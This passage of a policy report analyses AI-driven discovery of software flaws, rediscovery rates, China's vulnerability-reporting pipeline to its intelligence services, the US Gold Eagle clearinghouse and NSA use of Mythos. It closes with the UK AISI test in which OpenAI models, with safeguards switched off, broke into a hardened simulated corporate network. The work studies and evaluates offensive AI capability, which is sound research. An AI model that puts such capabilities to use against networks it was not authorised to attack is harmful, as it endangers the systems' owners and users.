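In practice, other people would find the easy flaws first and the losses would then slow down, so the last row probably overstates the losses by the third year. But a rate of 50% would still be hard to reconcile with the VEP's annual reviews, because other people would have found about 25 of the 50 flaws before the board first looked at them again. Even in 2017, Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as his team thought, agencies should keep fewer flaws or face "more aggressive scrutiny".

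### Whether AI has raised the rate

The most useful figures from 2026 come from Unit 42. Its system, NOVA, searches a project's code for possible flaws. It then writes a small program to trigger each one and reruns that program in a clean environment to confirm the flaw is real. Unit 42 compared the 14,090 confirmed flaws with public records and found only 85 matches, or 0.6%. Other people published most of those 85 two to eight weeks after NOVA found them.

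Unit 42 could match its findings only against published flaws, and most of what AI finds, including most of Anthropic's candidates, is still waiting in a queue. This may explain why little seems to have changed since 2017, when RAND found that outsiders exposed less than 1% of the flaws it studied within 90 days. If Anthropic's model and NOVA both found the same flaw in September, the flaw might not appear in any public record until the following year.

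Unit 42 also ran a more direct test, in which several AI models searched the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 unique to it. The other models together found 21% of the most productive model's flaws and 33% of the least productive model's.

This result supports both sides. It favors keeping flaws because different models mostly find different ones, so a rival using another model would miss most of an agency's stock. But an overlap of a fifth to a third is well above either of the 2017 figures, and it came from a single experiment rather than a year of searching. The overlap also depends on where the rival looks. Unit 42's models tended to agree more in small packages, where there are fewer flaws to find, but an intelligence service may never search most of those packages,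 while it will certainly search Windows and PHP.

AI also increases the number of people searching for flaws. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicted that much serious research would soon consist of pointing an AI agent at source code and typing "find me zero days". Suppose 30 teams search a popular program in a year and each has an independent 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Teams that use the same models will tend to miss the same flaws, which lowers the figure, but the assumed rate of 50% is still plausible for widely used software.

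Many of those now using AI to look for flaws are software vendors, who can read their own source code even when nobody else can. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and then fixed them. Any agency that had been keeping one of those flaws secret lost the use of it when Mozilla fixed it. Microsoft's AI system found 16 new flaws in Windows networking code, four of them critical, according to Resilient Cyber.

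AI's effect depends on who finds the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on open-source code because flaws are easier to find there. For a closed product such as Windows, AI may therefore help the vendor more than it helps a rival. The agency would lose its exploit more often, which lowers V, but its country would not face much more danger from rivals. In open-source software, AI also raises that danger.

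The evidence suggests that AI has raised the rate for popular software, but nobody has measured by how much. The 2017 figures may still be roughly right for obscure software.

### A Chinese model that can search the same code

The American case for secrecy rests partly on rivals being unable to find the flaws that American agencies find. GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Zhipu AI, weakened that assumption. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it privately.

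Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* on a test by the security company Semgrep of one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. A website with this flaw might let a customer see another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32% to 37%.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

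F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model with 50% precision and 32% recall would score about 39%. It would miss about two thirds of the flaws, and another model with the same score might not find the same ones.

According to Sivesind's headline, GLM-5.2 matched Mythos, but the Semgrep scores he reports are for Claude Code, not Mythos. He also warns that nobody has independently verified some of Zhipu's broader claims. In the US government test that Mosk cites, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos at writing exploits. A Chinese agency using GLM-5.2 might therefore find a flaw that Americans are keeping secret but still need skilled people to write an exploit for it, and China's intelligence services have such people.

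The same model could help the VEP's board, which until now has had to guess how likely rediscovery is. An American agency could download GLM-5.2 and run it repeatedly on software containing a flaw that the agency wants to keep secret. If the model found the flaw in 12 of 40 runs, a rival would probably find it soon, and the board should favour disclosure. If the model never found it, the case for keeping it would be stronger, at least until the next model came out. A rival may have better tools or staff, so the result would be more like a lower bound on p than an estimate of it, but it would still be better evidence than the board had in 2017.

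### The HAWK attack

Private laboratories can also publish a flaw that a government is keeping secret, without knowing that the government has it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, and HAWK's designers withdrew the candidate the next day. The attack had taken one researcher working with Mythos 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

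If HAWK had become a standard, an intelligence agency that kept such an attack secret might one day have been able to forge signatures on foreign software updates. Under the rule, however, the case against keeping it secret would have been strong. American systems would have used the standard too, so H would have been enormous, and any serious intelligence service could afford $100,000.

HAWK is an easy case because nobody had deployed it, so the disclosure exposed no unpatched machines and deprived no agency of a working tool. The disclosure is evidence of what an AI company will do, but it doesn't show what the NSA would have done. The main consideration for an agency deciding whether to keep a weakness like this one secret is that a company might publish it at any time.

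### Cheap replacements

One objection is that AI replenishes stocks of secret flaws as quickly as it depletes them. An agency that loses half of its 50 flaws every year needs 25 new ones a year, and NOVA found about 230 a day. Unit 42 rated 40% of those flaws high or critical under the current scoring system. An agency with a system like that could replace its losses even if others rediscovered its flaws at a very high rate.

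This argument suggests that government hacking will continue, but it gives little reason to keep any particular flaw. When an agency can replace an exploit, it loses at most the price of the replacement and the intelligence missed in the meantime. Suppose those add up to $500,000. In the earlier example of a flaw that could do $30 million of harm, expected harm at RAND's old rate of 5.7% was $1.7 million, so the government should now disclose that flaw even if AI has not raised the rate.

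A replacement flaw has to work against the same target. An agency reading a foreign minister's phone cannot use a flaw in a web server instead. Unit 42 says top human researchers still do better than AI at chaining flaws into complex exploits, which well-protected targets often require. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI-found flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Remote code execution flaws are among the most useful for breaking in. Replacing a flaw easily is probably realistic for ordinary servers and much less so for hardened phones.

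The supply of secret flaws may also shrink. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that vendors could use AI to find and fix flaws continuously, leaving fewer for governments to exploit. Schneier on Security (2026) predicts that the number of flaws found will keep rising, then fall as AI runs out of new ones to find, but does not say when.

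*You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* casts more doubt on fixing flaws one at a time. It describes a codebase in which engineers changed every database query to use a single safe function, then forbade any other method. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and stopped programmers from adding them back. Whole categories of exploit would disappear if most vendors did this, but new code will keep introducing flaws if they only patch what AI reports.

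A real shortage of flaws would reverse the argument, making the remaining ones more worth keeping secret. They would be the ones that AI had repeatedly missed, so a rival would be less likely to find them, and the agency would have trouble replacing them. The case for disclosing more is therefore strongest while AI is finding many flaws and could weaken afterwards.

### Old flaws on unpatched machines

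A flaw can still be useful after the vendor releases a patch. Healey reports that organisations take 243 days on average to install one. He also cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos, working from known flaws, produced eight distinct exploits within hours for well under $20,000. RAND described a related case, using the term "zombies" for flaws that still work in older versions of a product but not in the latest.

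Agencies can thus disclose a flaw and keep using it against targets that are slow to patch. They lose less by disclosing, which lowers V. This approach works badly against careful targets. Healey distinguishes between attackers who want many victims and spies who need to stay unnoticed inside one network for months. Once a flaw is public, defenders know what to look for, and a spy who uses it risks discovery.

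Slow patching also creates the best argument against rapid disclosure, which the simple rule leaves out. A published patch also helps attackers, and Healey says the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. If D is the extra harm that attackers do to people who have not yet patched, the rule becomes

p × H > V + D.

AI has probably raised D as well as p. But the vendor will usually patch the flaw eventually, so keeping it secret mostly postpones the harm D measures. The government avoids that harm only if people stop using the software before the patch comes out, or if they get faster at installing patches.

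Patching is not obviously getting faster. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. After outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, some people suspected that hurried patches were breaking systems. During such a rush to patch, releasing hundreds of minor flaws that an agency had been keeping could do more harm than good. An agency could reasonably release the dangerous ones first and space out the rest.

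The United States gives up less than China by disclosing a flaw, because China patched the PHP flaws much more slowly. An American agency that had disclosed a similar flaw would have kept most of its access in China for at least the first week, while a Chinese agency would have lost access to American servers faster. American companies may also be more likely to rediscover the flaws China keeps secret, because they have the stronger models and search the software that both countries use.

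A higher rate of rediscovery gives each government a reason to report more flaws to vendors, but not to the other government. If the NSA thinks Chinese hackers are about to find a flaw, it wants the vendor to patch it first. To judge how close they are, it needs to know how well Chinese AI can find flaws, and Beijing needs to know the same about American AI.

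## Does reporting a flaw to a government arm its hackers?

China requires vendors to tell the state about flaws that have no patch yet, and since July 2026 the United States has invited companies to do something similar. Both governments also run hacking operations, so a company that reports a flaw has reason to ask whether the government's hackers will see the report before the patch is out.

A spy agency's access to reports is much easier to document than its use of them. Laws, charters and membership lists can show who is entitled to see a report. But hackers who break in through an unpatched flaw leave no sign of whether they read about it in a report, bought it or found it themselves. Nobody appears to have published proof, for either country, that hackers used a flaw they took from a vendor's report under the present arrangements.

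### From MIIT's platform to an MSS office

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, traces where a flaw report can go after a vendor sends it to MIIT. It draws on regulations, database charters and membership lists, most of them in Chinese and on public websites.

| From | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor | MIIT's vulnerability platform | The 2021 rules |
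| MIIT's platform | The national emergency response team, CNCERT/CC, and a notification centre at the Ministry of Public Security | The 2021 rules |
| CNCERT/CC | The China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) | CNCERT/CC runs CNVD |
| CNVD | Its "technology collaboration organisations" | CNVD's charter and membership list |
| Some of those organisations | Hacking teams | Inference from the organisations' other work |

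The documents support every link except the one to hacking teams, which Cary and Del Rosso inferred from the membership list. They say one member, Beijing ITSEC, is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the MSS. Its public name describes only an information security testing centre, so they rely on other China specialists who have attributed its national parent body to the MSS. Another member, Topsec, is a military contractor that earlier reporting connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The list also includes a network centre that researches both attack and defence at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has supported military hacking campaigns.

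The stated purpose of this sharing is defensive. Members are supposed to use the data in the security services they sell, so that a customer's firewall can recognise an attack before the software vendor has a patch. Cary and Del Rosso think this could give Chinese security companies a real advantage over American ones, which usually learn of a flaw when it gets a CVE number or when someone attacks one of their customers. But the members include an intelligence service, and the same description of a flaw can help someone write either a firewall rule or an exploit.

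Nobody outside China has shown how much detail CNVD gives its members about a flaw, or how long before a patch they receive it. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can use MIIT's platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. Its public instructions indicate that some users can read some reports, but not which users. The Record's summary that the information reaches state-sponsored hackers therefore goes a little further than the evidence, which shows only that organisations that have worked with such hackers are entitled to receive it.

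Reports could also reach the MSS informally. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso found on the membership lists of MIIT's databases, 48 also report flaws to a separate database that the MSS runs. The China Software Testing Center, one of four bodies that oversee MIIT's platform, lists the MSS as a customer on its website. The rules already send the reports to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It hacks targets inside China, so it could use its copies for surveillance as well as for warnings.

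### Companies that supply the MSS directly

The MSS also collects flaws independently of MIIT, through companies recruited as "technical support units" for its own database, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). There were 15 of these companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The lower tiers have smaller quotas. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the minimums for all 151 companies add up to 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

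These totals are sums of quotas, and nobody has counted what the companies actually submit. The quotas average 13 flaws per company, fewer than one of them critical. A large security firm could easily exceed that, and a small one might meet it with trivial flaws. CNNVD credits none of its published entries to these companies, so outsiders cannot compare the quotas with actual submissions. Cary and Del Rosso say the MSS almost certainly evaluates the submissions for offensive use. That is also a judgement, but an intelligence service that collects critical flaws from 151 companies would probably consider using at least one.

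Companies join voluntarily. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* lists the rewards the MSS offers contributors, including money, certificates, honorary titles and preferential access to government contracts. Repealing the 2021 rules would leave this supply in place. The rules add flaws bought through bug bounties, which the MSS could not previously count on receiving, as Cary explained to the security news site Duo. Many vendors pay researchers for flaws through these programs, and a vendor in China must now pass the flaws it buys on to the state.

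### Delays and gaps in the Chinese databases

In 2017, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future produced the best early evidence that the MSS used what it received. Its analysts found that CNNVD published some of the most serious flaws late. They concluded that the MSS had probably passed these to its hacking teams and delayed publication while the teams used them. In March 2018, the company accused China of altering public data to hide the ministry's influence. Cary and Del Rosso add that the MSS deleted older data from the website after the 2017 findings.

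The argument was statistical and didn't trace any single report from the database to a hacking team. Serious flaws can also take longer to check, which would delay publication for innocent reasons. The deleted history is harder to explain that way, and its loss makes the original study difficult to repeat. CNNVD's entries now match what other public sources already contain.

CNVD also began publishing far fewer flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, after the 2021 rules took effect. Its section on these systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Because a patch would normally have led to a public entry, Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT receives such flaws and does not pass them to the manufacturers. They also give a more ordinary explanation, that CNVD now has to wait for a patch before it publishes,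 and industrial vendors are often slow to produce one.

One foreign manufacturer's experience is consistent with the more worrying interpretation. It was reporting flaws it found in its own products to MIIT, but told the researchers that MIIT sent it no reports of flaws others had found in them. Meanwhile, it was receiving far fewer reports from China than before. This is a single company's account, and the researchers cite only proprietary information from their own work. If its experience is typical, foreign firms that comply are giving the Chinese government information about their products and getting little for their own security in return.

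The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated Log4j, raised a similar concern at the time. It said China's rules may give the Chinese government access to serious flaws before anyone patches them, but it did not claim to have found an example.

### What counts of zero-days can show

If MIIT's reports were reaching hackers, Chinese groups might be expected to use more zero-days after September 2021. Microsoft reported such an increase in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* and called it a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso cite this to support their argument, but concede that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend.

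The numbers later fell. Recorded Future attributes 12 zero-days to China in 2023 and five in 2024. At the time of the company's 2025 analysis, China accounted for ten of the 104 zero-day exploits identified worldwide so far that year. The company takes the decline as a sign that Beijing is stockpiling flaws and saving the best for a crisis, though it acknowledges that outsiders may be seeing fewer of the attacks.

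So analysts have attributed a rise in Chinese zero-days to the rules and a fall to hoarding under the same rules. Either explanation could be right, but the counts give little support to a theory that fits both results. Twelve zero-days is also only about 0.6% of the 1,955 flaws that companies must submit to the MSS each year, so the count of detected zero-days might look much the same whether the MSS uses its submissions regularly or almost never.

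Recorded Future has other evidence for stockpiling. It says public disclosures by Chinese security firms, universities and laboratories have kept falling while the number of organisations supplying the MSS has grown, and that hacking contests have become more secretive. The 2024 Matrix Cup offered $2.75 million in prizes and published almost nothing about the winning exploits. Mosk found that Chinese companies are publishing more flaws in their own products, so not all Chinese disclosure is declining. This doesn't contradict Recorded Future's finding, which covers what researchers disclose about anyone's products.

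Much better evidence would be dates showing that a vendor reported a flaw to MIIT, that a state hacking group used it the following week, and that nobody else had known about it. The closest public case predates the rules. In November 2018, a researcher from Qihoo 360 won $200,000 for taking over an iPhone at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu. Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that hackers had used the same exploit against Uyghurs before the fix, and that American officials had traced it to the contest. If so, government hackers were using the exploit within two months of its demonstration in China, even though no law required anyone to report the flaws.

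Chinese state hackers exploit both known flaws and zero-days, as Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April. Their interest in zero-days would give them a reason to read MIIT's reports, but the testimony isn't evidence that they have done so.

### Microsoft stops sending early exploit code to China

Companies have to decide without that evidence, and in 2025 Microsoft decided to share less. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, it gives security firms in many countries details of flaws it is about to patch, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the patch is out. Most partners get the details a day before the patch, and some get them earlier. Chinese firms had belonged to the programme for years, although Microsoft expelled one, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for leaking.

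In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed groups linked to the Chinese state. It had sent details of the flaws to members of its partner programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It said hackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 7 July, the day before it released the patches. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which had bought the original flaws at a hacking contest that May, thought someone in the programme had probably used the details to build the exploits.

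Bloomberg News reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had changed the programme's terms. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample exploit code. They would instead get a general written description when the patch was released. Chinese firms therefore stayed in the programme but lost their head start, which was the main benefit of membership.

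This is the clearest case of a reporting law shutting down an existing exchange, although the law was not the only cause. Microsoft kept sending the code for almost four years after the 2021 rules took effect, even though it said in a 2022 report that they were "a major step" towards making zero-days a state priority. It stopped after an attack led it to suspect a leak. It has not published proof of one, and the hackers could have learned of the flaws some other way.

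The new terms also don't match the 2021 rules exactly. Article 7 requires vendors to report flaws in their own products, so a Chinese antivirus company that learned of a SharePoint flaw from Microsoft would not clearly have had to report it to MIIT. Microsoft may have doubted that the company would withhold a report on that basis, especially after what happened to Alibaba. And if Microsoft itself counts as a vendor in China, it must report the same flaw to MIIT within two days. Cary and Del Rosso found that at least some foreign firms comply with this duty. Even if the new terms kept flaws from reaching the Chinese government through Chinese companies, the government could still have learned of them from Microsoft.

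Chinese customers are among those harmed. The makers of their security products now start working on ways to recognise an attack when the patch comes out, which is also when any criminal can start studying the patch. Users in China install patches slowly, so this protection matters more there than in most countries.

### 360's thousand flaws

AI gives Chinese companies more findings that the state might want. In early 2026 the security company 360 said its AI system had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, including more than 50 high-severity ones in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office, Android and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. The company also finished first at the Tianfu Cup, revived that year, and said the system had helped find about half of the flaws it reported there, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons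 to Claude Mythos*.

Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, examined the company's announcements for the research group Natto Thoughts. He thinks the system is significant but does not match the reasoning Anthropic describes for Mythos. He compares it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of a researcher's work but leaves people to connect them. His analysis predates Zhou Hongyi's June speech about Tulongfeng.

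Outsiders can check very little of the list. The company's most impressive example is CVE-2026-32190, a critical flaw in Office that its agent supposedly found within minutes after everyone else had missed it for about eight years. 360 also claimed CVE-2026-24293, a flaw in the Windows kernel, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. The claim may be false, or this may be a case of rediscovery, in which 360 found the flaw independently and reported it later than the others or never reported it. If so, 360 and anyone it told had an unpatched way into Windows for a while.

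Benincasa worries more about who gets the findings than about how good the system is. He told Bloomberg, in a story Insurance Journal ran as *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, that close ties between Chinese firms and the state mean better discovery can "translate more directly into offensive use". Part of his argument is that the law forces researchers to report whatever they find, but this overstates the 2021 rules, under which 360 could lawfully tell Microsoft about an Office flaw without telling anyone else.

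According to Cary and Del Rosso, 360's chief executive said in 2017 that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Recorded Future names 360 among the firms that contribute flaws directly to the government. Benincasa's conclusion is therefore plausible for this company, even though his account of the law is too broad. Somebody must have reported the two flaws with CVE numbers to Microsoft. For most of the other thousand, no public record shows whether 360 told the vendor, the state, both or neither.

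### Gold Eagle

The United States had nothing comparable to MIIT's platform until this summer. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. The Treasury runs it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, described it as bringing "a wartime footing" to patching flaws.

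The order told the Treasury to consult the Secretary of War through the NSA's director, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates for companies thinking of taking part. That gave the NSA a say in the design from the start, but it doesn't establish that NSA staff can read the reports.

On K&L Gates' account, a report takes the following route to the vendor:

1. An AI company, bank or other participant chooses to submit what its model has found.
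2. Gold Eagle's software combines the submissions, removes duplicates, checks which flaws are real and ranks them.
3. It sends selected flaws to VINCE, a web platform where finders, vendors and coordinators can discuss a flaw privately.
4. Staff at the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, work with the vendor on a patch and a publication date.

The centre is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which built VINCE. An editor at the institute told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive about a slightly different route, in which VINCE itself would take in and analyse the AI reports before the coordinators saw them. The difference affects where details of the unpatched flaws are stored and whose staff can see them.

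Gold Eagle will probably receive only a small fraction of the flaws AI finds. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that most finders would still go to the vendor first. Katie Moussouris thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirmed findings and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers. But she said the coordination centre doesn't have enough analysts for a programme this size, and reports could wait weeks or months. That delay would give anyone with access to the reports more time to exploit the flaws.

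She also warned that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" by breaking into the central store, much as she had warned about MIIT's collection in 2021. A foreign spy could then benefit from American reports even if no American official misused them.

The order also tells Gold Eagle to coordinate who scans which software so that participants don't repeat each other's work. An intelligence agency could learn a lot from that schedule, even without reading the flaw reports. If it secretly knew of a flaw in a mail server and saw that three companies were about to search the same software with AI, it would know to use the flaw soon or expect it to be found and fixed.

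### What stops the NSA from using a report

No document published for Gold Eagle appears to forbid the NSA or the Pentagon from using a flaw before the vendor patches it. The launch statement contains no such limit. K&L Gates wrote on 29 July that the administration had published nothing on confidentiality or data sharing. CISA issued a fact sheet on 14 August, but in September the law firm Wiley still told clients in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that confidentiality might depend on contract terms or on policies the administration had not yet set.

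The strongest legal limit comes from an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits and public records requests when they share information about threats and flaws with the government. It also lets federal agencies use that information "solely" for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, and prosecuting certain crimes. Spying on a foreign ministry is not on the list, so a company could argue that the act bars the NSA from turning the company's report into an exploit.

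Three things weaken this protection. K&L Gates warns that a submission through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government under the act. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and it had lapsed more than once in the previous year. And the company would probably never learn of a breach, because an agency that used the flaw could say its own researchers had found it.

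The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is of limited help. Its board would presumably favour disclosing a flaw that a company is already trying to get fixed, but the process stops covering the flaw once the coordination centre tells the vendor, even if the patch is months away.

The institute is a federally funded research centre, which must act in the public interest and avoid conflicts of interest so that companies can trust it with secrets. But its sponsor is the Pentagon, and K&L Gates points out that such centres owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs. It is unsettled how that duty fits with a company's wish for confidentiality. CERT's coordinators have handled secret flaws for almost four decades and have built up trust among finders. The government would put that trust at risk if it exploited the reports, and this may restrain it more than any of the written rules.

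The NSA also joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in issuing guidance on good disclosure practice the day after Gold Eagle's launch, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The guidance is advice to other organisations and does not bind the NSA's own hackers.

### The NSA has its own copy of Mythos

The NSA may have little need for Gold Eagle's reports, because it can look for the same flaws itself. Bloomberg News reported on 30 April 2026 that the agency was using Mythos to find flaws in Microsoft software, according to Digital Today. The NSA was one of about 40 organisations with early access to the model. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, adds that the agency compared Mythos with its other tools and was impressed by its speed. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws the agency had found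 or whether it already knew of them.

That work could have been entirely defensive, since the government runs a lot of Microsoft software. But in June the Financial Times reported that the Anthropic engineers inside the agency were helping it use Mythos for offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the NSA is already using the model this way, while TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says it has begun exploring the idea. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, notes that it is unclear what part, if any, the engineers play in live operations. All of this rests on unnamed sources, none of whom identified a flaw or a target.

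The agency also has strong defensive reasons to use the model. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a milder account from an official, who told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours in a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Even by the milder account, the NSA has learned that a model can quickly find flaws in the government's most sensitive networks, and foreign services will have similar models before long.

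Microsoft's experience shows how many flaws AI can find in one product. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, according to internal slides that ProPublica obtained. The team planned to deal with the critical flaws first, the important ones in August, and then roughly 300 moderate ones. One manager urged engineers to hurry because the company treated 31 May as the date by which the rest of the world would have caught up.

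Suppose the NSA's copy of Mythos found a quarter of those 231 critical and important flaws. That share is plausible because Unit 42 found overlaps of 21% to 33% even between different models, although Microsoft's engineers have the source code and the NSA may not. The agency would then have known of about 58 serious flaws in SharePoint, some of which Microsoft expected to leave unpatched until August. Microsoft already knew of all of them, so the NSA would not have had to submit any to the VEP's board. The agency could have used them for up to four months without receiving a report from anyone.

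No public evidence shows that the US government used the reported flaws for hacking. It might have hesitated to rely on flaws in SharePoint, because American agencies use the software too and Chinese hackers had broken into it a year earlier. But hesitating would not have fixed any of the flaws, because only Microsoft could patch them and it was already working as fast as it could.

### How the two countries compare

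| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Must a vendor report an unpatched flaw to the state? | Yes, within two days | No |
| Spying or hacking bodies with access to the reports | The police directly, and an MSS office through CNVD | Unclear. The Pentagon helps run Gold Eagle and sponsors the institute behind VINCE |
| Published limit on offensive use | None known | The 2015 act, if it is in force and covers the report |
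| Evidence that hackers used what the state received | Suspicious delays at CNNVD, and a contest exploit from 2018 | None published |
| Public figures on flaws the state keeps | None | None, though agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in fiscal 2023 |

The case against China is stronger. The MSS can probably read what a vendor reports to MIIT, and someone there will quite likely consider using it. The route from MIIT to the MSS is documented, the MSS sets quotas for collecting flaws, and its handling of its vulnerability database has looked suspicious before. The evidence that reported flaws have been used is still circumstantial, and none of it involves a report that a vendor made under the 2021 rules.

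Nobody outside the US government knows whether reporting a flaw to it arms its hackers. Gold Eagle is less than five months old, and no researcher has traced its reports the way Cary and Del Rosso traced China's, so the lack of known abuse is weak evidence that the system is safe. The NSA was willing to exploit a dangerous flaw in American software for years with EternalBlue, although it had found that flaw itself.

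The biggest practical difference is that China requires reporting and the US does not. Vendors must by law report flaws to MIIT even if they distrust it, so China's government receives flaws from companies that would rather not share them. A company that distrusts Gold Eagle can send its findings straight to the vendor, as most finders already do, so US officials have to persuade companies that their reports will be safe. That gives officials a reason to publish a clear ban on offensive use, but they have not yet done so.

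A report from a vendor with better tools would also be more useful to the MSS than to the NSA. The NSA has one of the best flaw-finding models in the world and can search Windows or PHP itself, while Chinese models were some months behind in the tests Mosk cites. As Chinese models improve, each service will depend less on what companies tell it, and rules about who may read the reports will give less protection.

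The United States is more open than China about how it handles software flaws, but by less than Americans tend to assume. Washington has published the VEP's charter, and Congress and the press can ask questions about it. Neither government discloses how many flaws it keeps. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese system comes from charters and membership lists that Chinese organisations put online, and there is no equivalent list of who can read Gold Eagle's reports.

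Microsoft cut back its sharing with Chinese firms because it suspected leaks, but it published no proof that any of them had leaked. A Chinese company would have similar grounds for withholding its findings from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, even if the 2021 rules allowed it to share them, because the Pentagon helps run Gold Eagle and the NSA has reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks.

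## Can a state reveal hacking capability without giving up exploits?

Sharing a test score alone with a rival is safer than sharing a flaw, and neither country's rules on flaws cover it. But test results usually come with other information, such as how the model broke into the system, and some of that can be as sensitive as a flaw.

### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the models attacked the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

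*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build and whose security Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed. The network has three separately administered groups of Windows machines, one each for offices, IT management and research. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run software that looks for attacks. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier test networks, but not in this one.

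Each model started without a login on a machine connected to the network. AISI told it only to gain control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
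| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier AISI network, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

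Twelve runs is a small sample, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of solving the network twelve times in a row.

The test also made things easier for the models. AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so people using the public version should not expect these results. No security staff watched for intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they get into one.

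However, AISI gave the models no internet access or human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### What a rival could learn from it

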